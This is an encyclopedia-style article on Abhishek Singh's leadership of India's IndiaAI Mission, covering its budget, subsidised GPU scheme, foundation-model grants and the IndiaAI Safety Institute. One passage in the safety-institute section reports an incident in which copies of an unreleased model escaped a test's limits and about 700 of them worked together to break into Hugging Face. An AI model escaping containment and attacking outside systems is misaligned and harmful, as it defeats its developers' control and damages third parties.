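# Abhishek Singh and the leadership of the IndiaAI Mission and the IndiaAI Safety Institute

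## Abhishek Singh's career and the post of IndiaAI chief executive

Abhishek Singh is an Indian civil servant who was chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission, the national government's artificial intelligence programme, until the spring of 2026. The mission subsidises computing power for Indian companies and universities, pays for the development of Indian AI models, and houses a safety institute that the government announced in January 2025. India hosted the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, during Singh's last weeks in the post.

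On 31 March 2026 the Appointments Committee of the Cabinet, the small group of ministers that approves senior government postings, transferred Singh to the National Testing Agency as director general. The agency runs national entrance exams, including those for medical colleges, engineering colleges and undergraduate degrees. Singh still held the post in mid-September 2026, when he set out plans for the agency at home and abroad in Hindustan Times' *NTA aims to export Indian exam system as global ‘digital public good’* (2026).

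Singh's post as IndiaAI chief executive differed from that of a company chief executive. He held it as an additional charge, the Indian civil service's term for a second job that an officer does alongside a main one. The Cabinet had fixed the mission's budget before most of its work began, and ministers made many of its announcements.

### From district administration to AI

Each officer of the Indian Administrative Service (IAS), India's senior civil service, belongs to the cadre of a particular state. The national government can borrow officers from their states for limited terms, which is called deputation. Singh joined the IAS in the 1995 batch and belongs to the cadre of Nagaland, a small state in the north-east. Elets eGov's *Abhishek Singh*, a profile in a trade magazine on electronic government, also lists two engineering degrees from the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur and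 a master's in public administration from Harvard.

Much of Singh's early work was general administration in Uttar Pradesh and Nagaland, covering roads, irrigation, schools, elections and a polio vaccination campaign. The dates of the later postings are firmer, and Indian Television's *Abhishek Singh appointed director general of National Testing Agency* lists them most fully. From 2014 to 2017 Singh was an executive director at the Food Corporation of India, the state company that buys and stores grain, in charge of information technology, engineering and storage. Singh was also its chief vigilance officer, responsible for guarding against corruption. Singh then spent two years in Nagaland as principal secretary to the state's chief minister and, in 2018, home commissioner.

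Singh then returned to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). By Singh's own account on social media, which Tech Observer's *Abhishek Singh, IndiaAI chief, named NTA Director General in reshuffle* relays, this was a second stint there and it began on 2 October 2019. Between that year and 2024 Singh headed four bodies:

- MyGov, the government's website for consulting citizens and publicising policy.
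- The National e-Governance Division, which builds and supports digital services that many departments share.
- Digital India Corporation, the ministry's company for carrying out digital projects, which later became the legal home of the IndiaAI Mission.
- Karmayogi Bharat, which runs online training for civil servants and answers to the personnel department, outside MeitY.

The profiles give one span of years for all four jobs, so it is hard to tell how far they overlapped. It is also unclear how much credit Singh deserves for the best-known platforms of the period. DigiLocker, an online wallet for official documents, is a product of the National e-Governance Division, but it dates from 2015, so Singh inherited it. CoWIN, the booking and certificate system for covid vaccination, started during these years, in 2021, but it was part of the health ministry's vaccination programme. Elets eGov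 and Indian Television both list the agencies Singh ran, but neither credits Singh with a particular platform.

By late 2024 Singh was an additional secretary in MeitY, one rank below the ministry's top official, responsible for AI, emerging technologies, cybersecurity and digital skills. His central deputation was due to end on 3 December 2024. The Appointments Committee extended it to 20 June 2026 or until further orders, whichever came first, according to Indian Masterminds' *Central Deputation Tenure of IAS Officer Abhishek Singh Extended*.

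Singh became chief executive of IndiaAI no later than 31 January 2025, though the exact date is uncertain. On that day, Digital India's *UnionMinister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), a notice on a government website, listed Singh as both additional secretary and "CEO, IndiaAI". The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission only in March 2024, so Singh cannot have led it for six years, as Tech Observer says of the mission and other bodies. Six years is roughly the length of Singh's time in the ministry.

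During 2025 Singh took on a third job, as director general of the National Informatics Centre, which supplies much of the central government's computing and networks. The January notice does not mention this post. He held it by 2 September, since Priyadarshini (2025), in *India’s Abhishek Singh Named in TIME100 AI 2025 for Leading IndiaAI Mission*, gives him both posts. Elets eGov treats the ministry job as his main post and IndiaAI as an additional charge, while Indian Television lists the informatics centre first and the ministry second. Either way, the national AI programme shared its chief executive with at least one other large organisation.

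Priyadarshini wrote the article because *TIME* magazine included Singh in its 2025 list of the hundred most influential people in AI. Deccan Herald quotes Singh's remarks to *TIME* about voice services for some 500 million Indians who use the internet less. Singh said "A farmer should be able to call a toll-free number" and ask what to do about a crop. The listing is good evidence that Singh had become the programme's public face abroad, but it was chosen by editors and is little evidence of how well the programme was working.

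### The mission's seven pillars

The Cabinet, chaired by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, approved the mission in March 2024 with an outlay of 10,371.92 crore rupees (about 103.7 billion rupees) over five years. The government divided the work into seven "pillars". *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, includes the split between them that MeitY gave Parliament. The committee presented the report on 30 March 2026, the day before Singh's transfer.

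| Component | What the money is for | Crore rupees | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Access to GPUs, the chips that train and run large AI models | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models, meaning large models with many possible uses | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Capital for young AI companies | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | University places, and training labs in smaller cities | 882.94 | 8.5% |
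| Application Development Initiative | AI tools for problems that ministries and states put forward | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | Public access to non-personal data | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Safety tools, checklists and guidelines | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | Administration | 102.69 | 1.0% |

More than four-fifths of the mission's budget goes to chips, models and startups. The Safe and Trusted AI pillar, which houses the safety institute, gets about 0.2%, a fifth of what the mission sets aside for overheads. Part of the gap exists because checklists and research grants cost much less than GPUs. Even so, the plan left whoever ran the mission with very little money for safety work unless the government moved funds from elsewhere.

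The Cabinet approved the total and the seven components, so the table isn't a guide to Singh's own priorities. He ran Digital India Corporation at some point between 2019 and 2024, however, and may well have helped prepare the proposal. How the mission spent the money is a better measure of his record as chief executive. On computing, the largest item, it exceeded its initial goal of 10,000 GPUs. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, reported 38,000 in late 2025.

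### Who could decide what

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, was at the top of the chain of command. He also held the railways and the information and broadcasting portfolios. Jitin Prasada was the junior minister. S. Krishnan, the ministry's secretary and highest-ranking civil servant, came below the two ministers, followed by Singh as additional secretary and IndiaAI chief executive. Kavita Bhatia, a senior scientist in the ministry, was the mission's chief operating officer.

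The Cabinet gave the job of running the mission to an "independent business division" of Digital India Corporation, according to the release on PMIndia, the prime minister's website. By January 2025 the corporation had a different chief executive, Nand Kumarum. On paper, Singh ran a division of a company that someone else headed, while also holding a senior rank in the ministry the company belonged to. Singh's influence probably came more from the ministry rank than from the IndiaAI title, though it is difficult to separate the two because Singh held both.

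The Cabinet's release does not set out the chief executive's powers. It names no sum that the chief executive could approve alone and no class of decision that had to go higher. Some limits are clear anyway:

- The Cabinet settled the outlay, the seven components and the choice of Digital India Corporation as the mission's home. A chief executive could not add an eighth pillar or enlarge the budget.
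- The Appointments Committee controlled Singh's own term in the ministry, both in extending it and in ending it.
- The minister made the major announcements. On the occasion that the notice of 31 January 2025 describes, Vaishnaw announced more than 18,000 GPUs, a call for proposals for Indian foundation models, the safety institute and a set of funded applications. Singh, Bhatia and Kumarum attended.

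The government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, unveiled the national AI governance guidelines that MeitY published under the IndiaAI Mission's name. Digital India's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* lists Krishnan, Singh and Bhatia among those present, along with B. Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras.

The chief executive was most likely left with execution, which meant signing up cloud companies, running the funding competitions, and seeing that money and chips reached the winners. That work carries a lot of practical influence, because officials who draft the terms of a competition shape its result even when a minister signs it off. But an announcement during Singh's tenure is weak evidence that Singh made the decision behind it. The decisions on computing, the safety institute and the summit each need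 separate evidence of who made them.

### The change of leadership in 2026

Singh's transfer was part of a wider reshuffle that also brought in new secretaries for information and broadcasting and for mines, as Business Today (2026) reported. Bhuvnesh Kumar, chief executive of the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), the agency that runs the Aadhaar biometric identity system, was leaving for the tourism ministry in the same round, Tripathi reported in *Abhishek Singh Appointed NTA DG, Bhuvnesh Kumar Named Tourism Secretary*.

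The move raised Singh's rank. The government had cleared Singh for secretary-level posts in February, and it temporarily upgraded the testing agency job to a secretary's rank and pay. The transfer came less than three months before Singh's extended deputation at MeitY was due to end.

The government gave no public reason for choosing Singh or for the timing. Business Today noted that the transfer came about a month after the summit, which had drawn criticism over logistics and security. Tech Observer also noted this, but added that the press knew of no official document connecting the two. It suggested that the government wanted to bring someone with a record of execution into a troubled agency, and Indian Television made a similar suggestion. These journalists' inferences may be correct, but the transfer could also have been a routine rotation after more than six years in one ministry.

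According to The New Indian Express' *Centre appoints five senior officers to NTA amid NEET paper leak* (2026), the testing agency was already under criticism for a leak of the 2024 medical entrance paper when Singh was appointed, and the government sent it more senior staff after the 2026 paper leaked. These included four officials sent on 16 May, about six weeks after the transfer order. Scroll.in's *47 National Testing Agency officials sacked amid student protests* (2026) reported that the authorities had dismissed 47 agency officials by 25 July amid student protests.

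The government named no successor at IndiaAI in March, and the post stayed empty for about two months. In the meantime, on 13 April, MeitY created the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), with Vaishnaw's approval, to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators and to develop India's strategy on AI governance. Under MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), the minister chairs the group, the junior minister is vice-chair and the ministry's secretary convenes it. The other members include the principal scientific adviser, the chief economic adviser, the head of the government think tank NITI Aayog and the secretaries of three departments.

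The IndiaAI chief executive has no seat on it. This may be because MeitY regarded the mission as a body that carries out programmes and wanted strategy decided at a higher level. The vacancy is a less likely explanation, because the memorandum lists members by office and could have included the post while it was empty.

On 2 June, Indian Mandarins' *UIDAI CEO gets additional charge of CEO AI Mission* (2026) reported that the government had given the IndiaAI post to Saurabh Vijay, who would also remain chief executive of UIDAI. The mission confirmed the appointment on 5 June and announced Sudeep Shrivastava, a joint secretary in MeitY, as chief operating officer, the post Bhatia had held under Singh. Vijay is a 1998-batch IAS officer of the Maharashtra cadre who trained as a civil engineer. Before joining UIDAI, he oversaw expenditure in Maharashtra's finance department, according to Asianet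 Newsable (2026).

The mission's chief executive again has another large organisation to run. Singh's ministry post covered AI policy, so he was responsible for both the policy and the spending programme, whereas Vijay's other job is running the national identity system. Within the mission's new leadership, the direct link to the ministry is now Shrivastava, who holds a lower rank than Singh did.

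## Subsidised computing and Indian foundation models

Computing was the largest item in the mission's budget, and most of the subsidy went to companies and institutes building Indian AI models. Under the main scheme, private cloud companies owned the GPUs, a government tender fixed the hourly price, and approved users paid that price minus a state subsidy.

### How the scheme works

MeitY opened the tender on 16 August 2024, and 19 companies applied. Evaluators invited 13 to present, judged 10 technically qualified, and opened those companies' price bids on 22 January 2025, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). For each type of chip, the lowest bid set the price. The lowest bidder joined the approved list first, and rivals could join by matching its price. Approval lasts three years, with an option for a fourth. Later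 rounds have added suppliers and chips, and have revised prices.

Users apply through an online portal. IndiaAI describes the process in these steps:

1. The user registers with a government digital identity, such as a DigiLocker account, and proves eligibility. Students, researchers, startups, small businesses and government bodies can all apply.
2. The user submits a project proposal with a technical plan and an estimated bill.
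3. The portal automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU hours, which is about eight chips running for 26 days. A committee decides on larger requests once a month.
4. The user starts work within 30 days and pays the supplier whatever the subsidy does not cover.

Vaishnaw announced in January 2025 that the mission would pay up to 40% of eligible users' costs. The average tender price was then 115.85 rupees per GPU hour, according to MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025). A 40% subsidy would reduce that to about 70 rupees, close to the official rate of 65 rupees in *Transforming India with AI*, a PIB press office briefing from December 2025. The official rate is therefore probably an average, with better chips costing more. PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026) gives the rate less precisely, as under 100 rupees an hour, compared with more than 200 abroad.

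MeitY also advertised an average discount of 42% from market prices, but its market prices look unreliable. For six months' use of Nvidia's H100 SXM, a chip widely used to train large models, it listed a market price of 400.50 rupees an hour for a single chip. Its price for a set of eight works out at about 1,283 rupees an hour per chip. The lowest bid in both cases was 139 rupees an hour per chip. The scheme was probably still cheap, but these discounts are a poor guide to how much a startup saved.

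### Chips contracted, installed and used

The government's headline total rose from more than 18,000 GPUs in January 2025 to over 38,000 by December. Most of these were chips that suppliers had agreed to offer, and many were not yet running.

| Date | Offered or contracted | Installed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 18,693 | 14,461 |
| Mid-2025 | 34,333 | About 17,374 |
| December 2025 | Over 38,000 | No separate figure |

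In March 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that suppliers had offered 14,517 GPUs at the lowest-bid prices (Rajya Sabha, 2025). MeitY announced in May that a second round of bidding had brought the contracted total to 34,333 (*India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs*, 2025). Only about half of those were running when the magazine Outlook Business reported officials' warnings of a "supply crunch". Two of the original ten suppliers, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had yet to deploy their chips, according to the magazine's *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. They told the mission that their agreements gave them until 7 August.

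The December briefing describes the 38,000 GPUs as "onboarded" in one place and "deployed" in another, so it's unclear how many were installed during Singh's tenure.

Usage is harder still to measure. In July 2026, after Singh had left, Vaishnaw told Parliament that the mission had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, as ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported. That figure counts the hours approved, not the hours used. All 38,000 chips running day and night would supply that many hours in about ten days. Sarvam AI's allocation alone is almost twice as large, so the July total either leaves out some of the model developers or contains a mistake.

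Subsidised demand may well be leaving some of the scheme's chips idle. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* reported in October 2026 that the scheme's suppliers were looking for customers outside India, though the reason could just be that foreign customers pay more.

The mission also spent more slowly than planned. *India AI Mission* (2026), an analysis by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, shows spending of 19 crore rupees in 2024–25 (a crore is ten million). The government cut its estimate for the following year from 2,000 crore to 800 crore, then budgeted 1,000 crore for 2026–27. On those figures, the mission would use less than a fifth of its total outlay in the first three of its five years.

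### How the mission chose and paid model developers

The competition for model developers opened on 30 January 2025, when Vaishnaw launched a call for proposals. According to IndiaAI's *Information Webinar on Call for Proposals for India's Foundation AI Models*, a panel of experts from IndiaAI, the division Singh headed, would judge each team's ability, technical approach, timetable, planned uses and finances. Shortlisted teams would then give a detailed presentation. Singh was probably more involved in this selection than in most of the mission's large decisions, although Vaishnaw announced several of the winners and no published record shows how much Singh's view influenced the outcome.

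Applicants had sent in 506 proposals by the deadline of 30 April, according to IndiaAI's *Building India's Foundational AI Models*. The mission chose Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru startup, on 26 April, and announced Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI in May. Eight more joined in September, which made twelve:

- BharatGen, a consortium based at the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay
- Avaatar AI, Zenteiq, Gen Loop, Intellihealth and Shodh AI
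- Fractal Analytics, and Maker's Lab, which is part of the technology company Tech Mahindra

The projects differed a lot in size and purpose. Soket proposed a general model with 120 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Gnani proposed a voice model with 14 billion. BharatGen had the broadest plan, covering text, speech and images in 22 Indian languages, and launched its first model in June 2025. It also received the most money, between 900 and 988.6 crore rupees according to *From Proposals to Products*, an assessment by the Delhi research institute IMPRI.

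The official accounts of what the state pays are hard to reconcile. The call offered grants or computing credits, which the mission would release as teams met milestones. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported that model developers would get free computing, while other users would still get a 40% subsidy. The press office wrote in February 2026 that grants and equity supported "up to 25% of compute costs". Taken literally, this would give the chosen developers less help than ordinary users. The 25% probably comes on top of the computing subsidy and helps with other costs, such as data and staff.

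Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers* reported that the call allowed IndiaAI to invest in the companies it funds in exchange for equity at a later stage, on terms both sides agreed. Some private investors feared conflicts with a government shareholder, according to *MeitY may seek equity in exchange for subsidised GPU access*, but Soket was willing to give up a stake for 2,000 GPUs.

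Singh also told applicants in February 2025 that they could sell their models, but that the government would "retain full autonomy to use it for public good", according to Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*. Teams could build on existing open-source models if they convinced the experts.

Open release is less certain, because the ministry's selection criteria do not mention it. Singh later said that government-sponsored language models would be publicly available, and Sarvam promised to make its models open source, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. Both public commitments are clear, but they don't show that every developer's contract requires open release.

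### Sarvam AI's allocation

Sarvam received 4,096 H100 SXM chips for six months from Yotta Data Services, one of the approved suppliers. Running continuously, the chips would provide about 17.9 million GPU hours. At the lowest bid of 139 rupees an hour, that would cost about 249 crore rupees, close to the 246.71 crore Outlook Business reported. The mission's subsidy of 98.68 crore, or 40%, cut the price to about 83 rupees an hour. Sarvam accounted for 88% of all the computing subsidy the mission had awarded by then.

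That left about 148 crore rupees to pay, which is odd if model developers were supposed to get free computing. The equity arrangement may explain it. By June 2026, after Singh's transfer, the government had received, in return for GPU support, debentures that must convert into Sarvam shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake in AI Startup Sarvam* expected them to become 1–2% of a company valued at about $1.5 billion. At roughly 90 rupees to the dollar, the unsubsidised part of the bill is about 1.1% of that valuation. The state may therefore have covered that part in exchange for the debentures, but this is a guess from the arithmetic, and Free Press Journal puts the state's contribution at up to 40%.

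The original plan was for an open-source model with 120 billion parameters, but Sarvam produced two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion. IMPRI lists the smaller one among three models that mission teams had launched by February 2026, while Singh was still in charge. The smaller model is open source and covers 22 Indian languages. It has a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model runs on each piece of text, so it is cheaper to use than a model of the same size that runs in full.

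Official announcements have mostly given numbers of GPUs, proposals and parameters. These are no substitute for test scores comparing the models' quality with that of rivals released at the same time. In February 2026, the Takshashila Institution judged that the most advanced reasoning still came from American and Chinese laboratories. It was assessing India's general position, so its judgement is only weak evidence of how well Sarvam's models answer questions in Tamil, for example.

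### Singh's case for domestic models, and the objections

Singh began his case for Indian foundation models by saying that India relied on foreign systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama, while China had built DeepSeek. He was speaking on a visit to Gujarat three days before the call opened, according to StartupTalky's *MeitY Requests Ideas for Developing India's Own AI Foundation Paradigm*. Such reliance is an understandable worry for a government that wants to put AI into public services, since a foreign supplier can raise prices or withdraw access.

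The other part of the case was about who could use AI. The mission asked for models trained on Indian data, and Singh argued for voice services that would reach people who rarely go online, like the farmer with a toll-free number in his remarks to *TIME*. Such services have to understand regional languages and accents, often over a poor phone line. This seems the stronger argument for public money, because the people who would benefit most are not very profitable customers. But it is a better argument for speech and language models than for a general model meant to compete with ChatGPT.

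The obvious objection is that India's developers work with far less computing than the leading laboratories, and their models may never catch up. Takshashila Institution describes a different goal, which is to spread useful AI through farming, health care and education. This answers the objection convincingly for uses such as a crop-advice line, which doesn't need the world's best reasoning. It is less convincing for the minister's own target, since Vaishnaw urged the newly chosen teams in May 2025 to aim for the global top five in their fields.

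Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that computing gets cheaper every year without Indian help, so the state should spend more on data in Indian languages, which no one else will collect. The mission's own tenders give mixed support to his premise about prices. Between January and May 2025, the lowest on-demand price for a single H100 fell from 170 to 153 rupees an hour for the SXM version but rose from 140 to about 169 for the NVL version. Sahdev also complains that India is buying chips that will soon be scrap, but he is mostly wrong, because the suppliers own the chips and bear that loss. A team that waits for cheaper computing also falls further behind. His point about data is harder to rebut, since the datasets platform gets only 1.9% of the mission's budget.

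Training a model from scratch also takes long enough that a better open model may be free to download by the time an Indian team finishes. Singh's rule that teams could start from existing open-source models was a sensible partial answer, since it let them use their computing for Indian languages. Teams that do this still rely to some extent on whoever made the original model.

The mission's division of its computing subsidies is also open to criticism. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, quotes figures from an analysis of 304 approvals up to 8 October 2026 by ThePrint, an Indian news site. Model developers had received 83% of the 1,275 crore rupees in committed subsidies, while researchers, students and fellows had received 0.8%. Some researchers got a subsidy of 18 rupees. The analysis includes the six months after Singh's transfer,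 but Takshashila Institution had already put the model developers' share above 85% in February.

Some concentration is unavoidable, because training one large model takes thousands of chips and a doctoral project may need only a few. But the scheme's stated aim was to widen access, and 0.8% for researchers seems a poor result. An industry source also told Business Standard that more than 60% of startups requesting access wanted GPUs for inference, or running a finished model for customers.

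Private money was also concentrated. Sarvam raised $234 million in 2026, while most of the other chosen startups had raised only a fraction of that, according to TelecomLive's *AI mission startups face funding gap*. Some of them may finish a model with public help and then struggle to pay to run it.

### Chariot-1 and Sarvam's Chinese models

On 26 November 2026, almost eight months after Singh's transfer, S. Krishnan, the ministry's secretary, launched two Chariot-1 models, which Chariot Artificial Intelligence had trained from scratch in India. One is a language model and the other turns text into speech in English and ten Indian languages. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes the company as one of the first four teams the mission selected. None of the four had that name in 2025, so the company is presumably one of them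 renamed, perhaps Gan AI, which had proposed a text-to-speech project.

Language models split text into short pieces called tokens, and they often need many more tokens for Hindi or Tamil than for English, which makes those languages slower and more expensive to process. Chariot-1's method maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 shared letters. It needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens for Indian text than OpenAI's GPT tokeniser, and it improved results in Indian languages by 5–8% for the same amount of computing. A second method trains three sizes of a model together, 62% faster than training them separately. These efficiency gains are the kind one would expect if Singh's argument about Indian languages is right, but they don't measure how Chariot-1 compares with the best foreign models.

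The other event, which was more awkward for the government, was Sarvam's launch in mid-November of Token Factory, a service that sells access to several AI models running on computers in India. Its catalogue includes models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI alongside Sarvam's own. The launch set off an online backlash, according to *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle. In the same week, Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned against dependence on foreign models, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026).

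The government denied any misuse of the mission's support, saying the support was for developing Indian models and was separate from Sarvam's commercial services. Sarvam added that the platform ran on GPUs it had bought with private investment, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). If that is true, the accusation that Sarvam misused public chips is wrong.

The episode still suggests that Sarvam saw demand its own models could not meet. The government may soon try to shift that demand. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models in critical sectors* (2026) reported that ministries might ask defence and aerospace users to put Indian models first. For other customers, running Chinese models in India reduces the dependence that worried Singh, because DeepSeek cannot switch off a copy on Sarvam's machines. Those customers would still rely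 on a Chinese laboratory for the next version.

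## The IndiaAI Safety Institute

Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025 as part of the mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar. Safety institutes in other countries test AI models for dangerous abilities and develop ways to measure such risks. As of October 2026, India's institute had a written mandate, a call for partners and funded research projects, but it was probably not yet a separate organisation.

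### Whether the institute exists

Official descriptions of the institute's status conflict, and they do not move steadily from plan to reality:

- In January 2025, IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) reported that the institute "will be set up" and that the mission would incubate it.
- In May 2025, IndiaAI invited organisations to become partners of an institute that "has been established".
- In November 2025, Krishnan wrote that the mission "has instituted" it. This was in the foreword to MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the national policy framework for AI.
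- In February 2026, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official explainer, listed the institute among the new bodies that the Guidelines recommended establishing.
- In March 2026, New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, reported that the institute "is working" to build safety and trust in AI.
- In October 2026, Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said it would add to its 13 safety projects after the institute's formal constitution, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

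Shrivastava's remark is the best evidence of the six. The chief operating officer would know the institute's status, and officials seldom have a reason to understate the progress of their own bodies. But the phrase is the reporter's paraphrase, and it could mean anything from creating the institute to signing an order for a team already at work.

None of these documents names a director, staff or premises for the institute, or lists a separate budget for it. The contact address in the May 2025 call appears to belong to a ministry fellow who worked on the Global Partnership on AI, an international body. Takshashila Institution's table of budget figures has a single line for the whole mission.

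An order or a budget for the institute could exist without publicity, but that would be odd, because MeitY publicised two other AI bodies in *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group* and *Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee*.

Singh headed the mission for the first 14 months after the announcement. It is unclear how responsible he was for the delay, since the ministry would probably have had to issue the order setting up the institute, as it did for the AIGEG.

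### The debate in 2024

Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes in late 2023, and other governments soon considered their own. In *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, an essay for the think tank Carnegie India, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) compared the national approaches and asked whether India needed an institute too. By December 2024 the Indian government had consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies about the institute's scope and operating model, according to its answer to Parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2024).

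Supporters argued that India could be a bridge between rich countries, which had most of the institutes and advanced models, and developing countries, which would use the models with little say in how they were tested. The argument has some merit, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may well answer it in Bhojpuri, and a laboratory in California has little reason to check. But other countries will want India in this role only if its institute produces tests and results they can use.

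The institute has no regulatory powers, which almost entirely avoids the main worry, that India would create another regulatory bureaucracy and burden startups with approvals and paperwork. That objection is reasonable for a licensing body but weak for a testing laboratory, which can look for problems without delaying products.

### How hub and spoke works

The institute is meant to have a small central office, the hub, which coordinates work at partner organisations, the spokes. Under IndiaAI's call of 9 May 2025, each partner would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell". The institute would assign work to each cell based on its partner's expertise and the areas the partner had offered to cover, and could change the assignments as needs changed.

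Universities, research institutes, government agencies, startups and companies could apply if they had technical expertise in AI and the necessary infrastructure. Each organisation could submit one proposal, alone or with others. The mission extended the deadline from 9 June to 9 July.

This design suits a body with little money. Many of India's AI researchers already work at universities, and the institute can use them without recruiting them to government jobs. But people in the cells may have other work to do, and they need someone at the centre to set common methods, or they could produce incompatible tests. MeitY's drafting committee seems to have seen this problem, as it recommended a dedicated secretariat for research, drafting and training.

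Opening the scheme to companies also creates a risk of conflicts of interest, because a company that sells AI models could in principle host a cell of the institute that evaluates them. The institute would need strict rules to stop such a company from judging its own products or its rivals'.

### What the institute can and cannot do

IndiaAI gave the institute four jobs: research on Indian safety tools and benchmarks, frameworks and guidelines for AI governance, training, and preparation for more advanced AI systems. The Guidelines say the institute should test AI systems for risks, draft standards and testing methods, advise regulators and companies, and represent India in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It should also help publish guidance on how existing laws apply to AI.

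The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model or require a developer to submit one for testing before release. The Guidelines are not law, and they leave enforcement to sector regulators, such as the Reserve Bank of India for finance. The institute could test a model that a developer shares voluntarily, one that anyone can download, or one already on sale.

Britain's institute also started without such powers, and it has tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. These agreements depend on developers believing that working with the institute's experts is worth the effort. India would find it hard to arrange similar agreements before it has a team of experts.

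Access before release matters because some of the most serious incidents of 2026 took place inside laboratories. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) describes one in which copies of an unreleased OpenAI model escaped the limits of a test. In around five days, about 700 of them worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research. OpenAI took about two months to fully understand what had happened. An institute that can examine only finished products could not have detected the incident.

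Specialists disagree about how much power India should take to regulate AI. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the company AiEnsured called for an independent regulator that could demand tests of high-risk and frontier AI, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay a release. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, replied in effect that India mostly uses models that others have built. He would keep rules for models voluntary until an Indian laboratory trains frontier models, but would set binding rules for organisations that use AI for hiring, credit, insurance or public services.

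Mangalwedhe's approach fits what India can most easily enforce, because the users are in India while most of the laboratories are abroad. It would do little about models that are dangerous regardless of who uses them. India could require testing before those models are sold in its large market, though some developers might respond by releasing their models there later. Both specialists want more independent testing, which the institute could provide without a new law.

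### The 13 funded projects

The mission has funded safety research since before the institute's announcement. It selected eight projects from its first call for proposals, and had told Parliament about them by December 2024. The themes of this early work included:

- bias mitigation, or reducing unfair differences in how a system treats groups of people
- machine unlearning, or removing the influence of particular training data from a finished model
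- explainable AI and privacy-enhancing tools
- algorithm auditing and tests for AI governance

A second call was open by the end of January 2025 and covered watermarking and labelling of AI-generated content, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection. In October 2026 Shrivastava gave a total of 13 projects, which suggests that the mission picked five from this round.

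Machine unlearning is one example of such research. If a developer finds that a model's training data included private medical records, unlearning aims to remove their influence without retraining the whole model, which could cost as much as the original training. A common method is to train the finished model briefly to do worse on those records, while continuing to train it on other data so that it keeps its general abilities.

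The output is an altered model, which researchers compare with one that never saw the records. This comparison is the difficult part, because a model may stop repeating a record when asked for it directly but still reveal it when the question is reworded or after a little more training. A useful project would therefore need a reliable test of forgetting as well as a method for it.

Unlearning could help Indian companies comply with data protection law, but the government can learn very little from it about whether a new model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or will evade its developer's controls. Most of the early themes likewise concern fairness, privacy and transparency. These are real problems in a country where banks and hospitals are adopting AI, and foreign institutes are unlikely to study bias by caste or religion closely. Stress testing and risk assessment, from the second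 call, are closer to the work other countries' institutes are known for.

The pillar has only 20.46 crore rupees. If all of it went to the 13 projects, they would get an average of less than 1.6 crore each, and nothing would be left for an institute. Sarvam AI's computing subsidy alone was almost five times the pillar's total funding. The Guidelines called for "adequate resources" for the institute but gave no figure.

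### The Guidelines, the AIGEG and the expert committee

In July 2025, MeitY appointed the committee that drafted the Guidelines, with Ravindran, the professor from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, as its head. The committee's general approach was to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. One of the Guidelines' seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". The committee judged that existing laws could deal with many of the risks and that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage. Companies would follow voluntary standards, some of which might later become compulsory.

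On paper, the committee took severe risks seriously. It listed loss of control over AI systems among six categories of risk. It recommended human approval at critical decision points, with automatic cut-offs where machines act too fast for people to intervene. It also proposed a national database to which organisations could report AI incidents without fear of penalties.

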